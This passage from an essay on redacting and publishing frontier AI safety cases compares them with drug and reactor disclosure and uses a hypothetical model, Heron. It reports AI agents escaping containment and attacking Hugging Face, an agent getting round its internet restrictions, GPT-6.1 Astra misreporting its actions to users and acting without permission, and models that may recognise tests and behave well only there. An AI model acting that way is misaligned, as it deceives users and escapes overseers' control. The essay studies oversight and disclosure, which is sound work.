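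On claim 5, the reader learns that detection was weaker than the 92% average on a common kind of task. She doesn't know that the rate there was 60%, but she knows enough to doubt that the monitoring works everywhere people will use Heron.

Real disclosures about monitoring have been less complete. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the original attack. In September the system flagged another escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. These times are encouraging, but they come from two incidents that the system caught, and a reader judging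 a claim like Heron's would also need to know how many incidents it missed.

Heron's reader can reject the conclusion on her own, because one failed claim may be enough, but she can't accept it without taking on trust claim 3, which claims 2 and 5 depend on. The length of a deletion is a poor guide to its importance, since the 900 deleted pages of scenarios affect her judgement less than the two deleted words about the retest.

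### Redaction grounds with no close counterpart in medicine

Medicines regulators delete passages mainly to protect companies and patients. Frontier AI statutes allow deletions for public safety and cybersecurity, but some passages covered by these broad terms become harmless much sooner than others.

Hazardous detail, as in gaps A and B, could help someone build a weapon. The nearest precedent is reactor security, and the distinction from the Oconee dispute applies here too. Publishing the finding that Heron adds five points wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but describing the step where it helps most might. This reason for withholding detail doesn't expire on its own, so specialists should review each such deletion every year, since detail that has reached textbooks no longer needs protection.

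A test for an AI model can stop working once it is published, unlike a drug trial whose protocol becomes public. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model may have seen the published scenario and its preferred answer. It might then score better without behaving better, or recognise the test and behave well only there. Buhl and colleagues include the evaluation script in the evidence for their sample safety case. That is right for a reviewer, but putting the script on a public website would be risky.

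Heron's company could publish 20 of the 400 scenarios and write new ones to replace them. The assessor should draw the 20 at random so that the company can't pick the most flattering ones. The company can publish the rest when it stops using them.

The third ground covers safeguards that a public description would weaken. Belfield discusses it in relation to the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies promised to be open with the public, except where openness would increase risk or disproportionately reveal commercial information, and to share what they couldn't publish with trusted actors such as their home governments.

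*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that a company tell the public only whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments. Governments would get the details, such as the company's level on the five-level security scale developed at the research organisation RAND. This would protect the safeguards, but it would give readers no specifics to dispute. Heron's company can safely add what kind of attacker it expects to stop, how long the testers tried and how many weaknesses remain.

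Belfield also observes that secrecy achieves little when outsiders can already see the facts. A company might want to hide which computing cluster it trains on, but satellite images can reveal a very large cluster and its power supply.

The company should publish text it deleted to protect a safeguard once it has repaired or replaced that safeguard. But repairs can be postponed repeatedly, as they were at Oconee, so each deletion also needs a final date.

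| Ground | Heron's gaps | What ends it | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | A and B | The detail becomes common knowledge | None, but specialists review it every year |
| Spoiled test items | F | The company retires the scenarios | One year, when the argument lapses |
| Weakened safeguards | C, E and H | The company repairs or replaces the safeguard | Six months, when it publishes at least the nature of the problem |

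The company can fill gaps D and G now, so they don't appear. The six-month date is a judgement. A fault that nobody knows how to repair might justify an extension, if the assessor agrees publicly.

OpenAI has set itself much shorter limits for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* lists limits of six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially ones involving third parties, can take longer. Leaving that category open-ended is understandable, but the most serious incidents are likely to fall into it.

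### Where the precedents stop helping

In the example, an assessor has read the text removed from every gap except the two that went to biosecurity specialists. In most countries, no licensing body guarantees that anyone outside a real AI company has read the text the company removed.

The American position is less clear. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 commentary, argues that an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in effect created a licensing regime, although the testing was nominally voluntary. It cites the government's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable and limits on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It complains that nobody knew what a company had to show, and that officials might keep the standard secret even after writing one. If this is right, officials can hold up a model without publishing either the company's argument or their own reasons, which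 is worse for readers than any of the drug or reactor systems.

Courts and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about testing and governance makes it hard to verify AI companies' safety claims or assign liability. They cite nuclear security research that found thorough documentation can reduce an operator's exposure to liability and improve its access to insurance. The recommended documents satisfy outsiders while protecting sensitive information. An insurer might well ask to read Heron's file, but would have no duty to tell anyone else what it found.

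Models also change faster than regulated products. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to one system in a given context, but an AI company can change both in an afternoon. In the sample case from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must prepare a new case.

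That rule is sensible for training, but it can miss changes elsewhere. If Heron's company replaced its filters in April without retraining the model, the figure of 99.5% would describe software no longer in use. The public text should therefore give the versions of the model, filters and monitors, and the company should withdraw a claim when the part it describes changes. A regulator that takes weeks to agree on deletions, as EMA does, would often publish text about a superseded version.

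The evidence is also less standardised. Companies developing similar drugs can often use the same outcome measures, and regulators tell them which ones to use. There is no such agreement on how to test whether a model helps with weapons, or on how much gain is tolerable. The company set Heron's limit of 15 points itself, and another developer might use a harder task and a limit of 10. Fixed headings would help readers find each company's results but not compare them.

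OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, as a common measure of progress. In late 2026 it published its models' scores over time and suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set capability limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Publishing them was still useful, but readers can do less with them than with the results of a trial that other researchers could repeat.

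### A decision not to release: GPT-6.1 Astra

An AI company that shelves a model can leave as little public trace as a drug company that abandons an unannounced application. OpenAI, however, gave reasons when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the account that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal of two ways in which the new model had got worse. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said this model wasn't among those whose training it had paused that month after an agent got round its internet restrictions.

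In Heron's terms, claim 4 failed. Jain gave only the direction of change for both problems, which is one of the weaker kinds of substitute statement. Someone judging the decision would need the rate of deception in each model, the limit OpenAI applied and the number of runs. People already using GPT-6 Astra have the strongest interest in these figures, because they can't learn from "worse than its predecessor" how often the predecessor deceives its users.

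Some reasons for redacting are weaker when a model has been shelved. The public can't use it, so describing how to get round its filters does less harm, provided other models don't use the same filters. But OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base and will probably want to reuse the tests, so it has good reason to keep the test items private, though it could still publish the results.

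Companies also have different incentives when they explain shelving a model than when they defend a release. Shelving a model can make a company look careful, and Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for being open about it. But a company would have much less reason to explain its decision if it had found that the previous model, still on sale, had the same fault.

### What OpenAI's safety-case plans say about publication

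On 28 September 2026, the day the Journal reported the cancellation, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework.

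The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misaligned conduct. They call for written dissents, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and an account of the remaining risks. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover use inside the company or public release. A safety case written under them would therefore be relevant to claims like Heron's fourth and fifth, but it wouldn't be a complete argument for deployment.

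Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines lists public disclosure as a step in investigating incidents, after the search for causes and the review of what went wrong. A promise to report incidents is valuable, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing its argument for continuing a training run. The written dissents would be especially worth publishing. They would serve the same purpose for a safety case as the FDA's separate staff reviews did for a drug, though dissenters might write more cautiously if they expected publication.

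By 18 November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but all these readers are inside the organisation.

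OpenAI also released some facts about its controls. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and that it can now halt output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Neither figure would help an attacker much, which suggests that companies don't need to keep everything about their safeguards secret.

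Outsiders will see some of the safety cases through the assessments OpenAI arranged in November. OpenAI said public reports from independent assessors can give people "a clearer view" of how laboratories manage risk (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Transluce, one of the four assessors, will receive safety case documentation during a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, according to Mowshowitz.

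Apollo Research has better terms. OpenAI may ask it to delete confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a deletion affects its conclusions and what readers can no longer assess. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Under these terms, Heron's company would have struggled to defend gap D, whose main effect was to hide a weak test.

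Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI argue that the overall arrangement still makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They have a grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack and know how such negotiations work.

OpenAI's own staff have argued for going further. When the company introduced its incident disclosure rules in September, its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said that outsiders should be able to examine the evidence behind decisions on developing AI (Wired, cited in The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). By December, InfoCom reports, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role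 governments would play.
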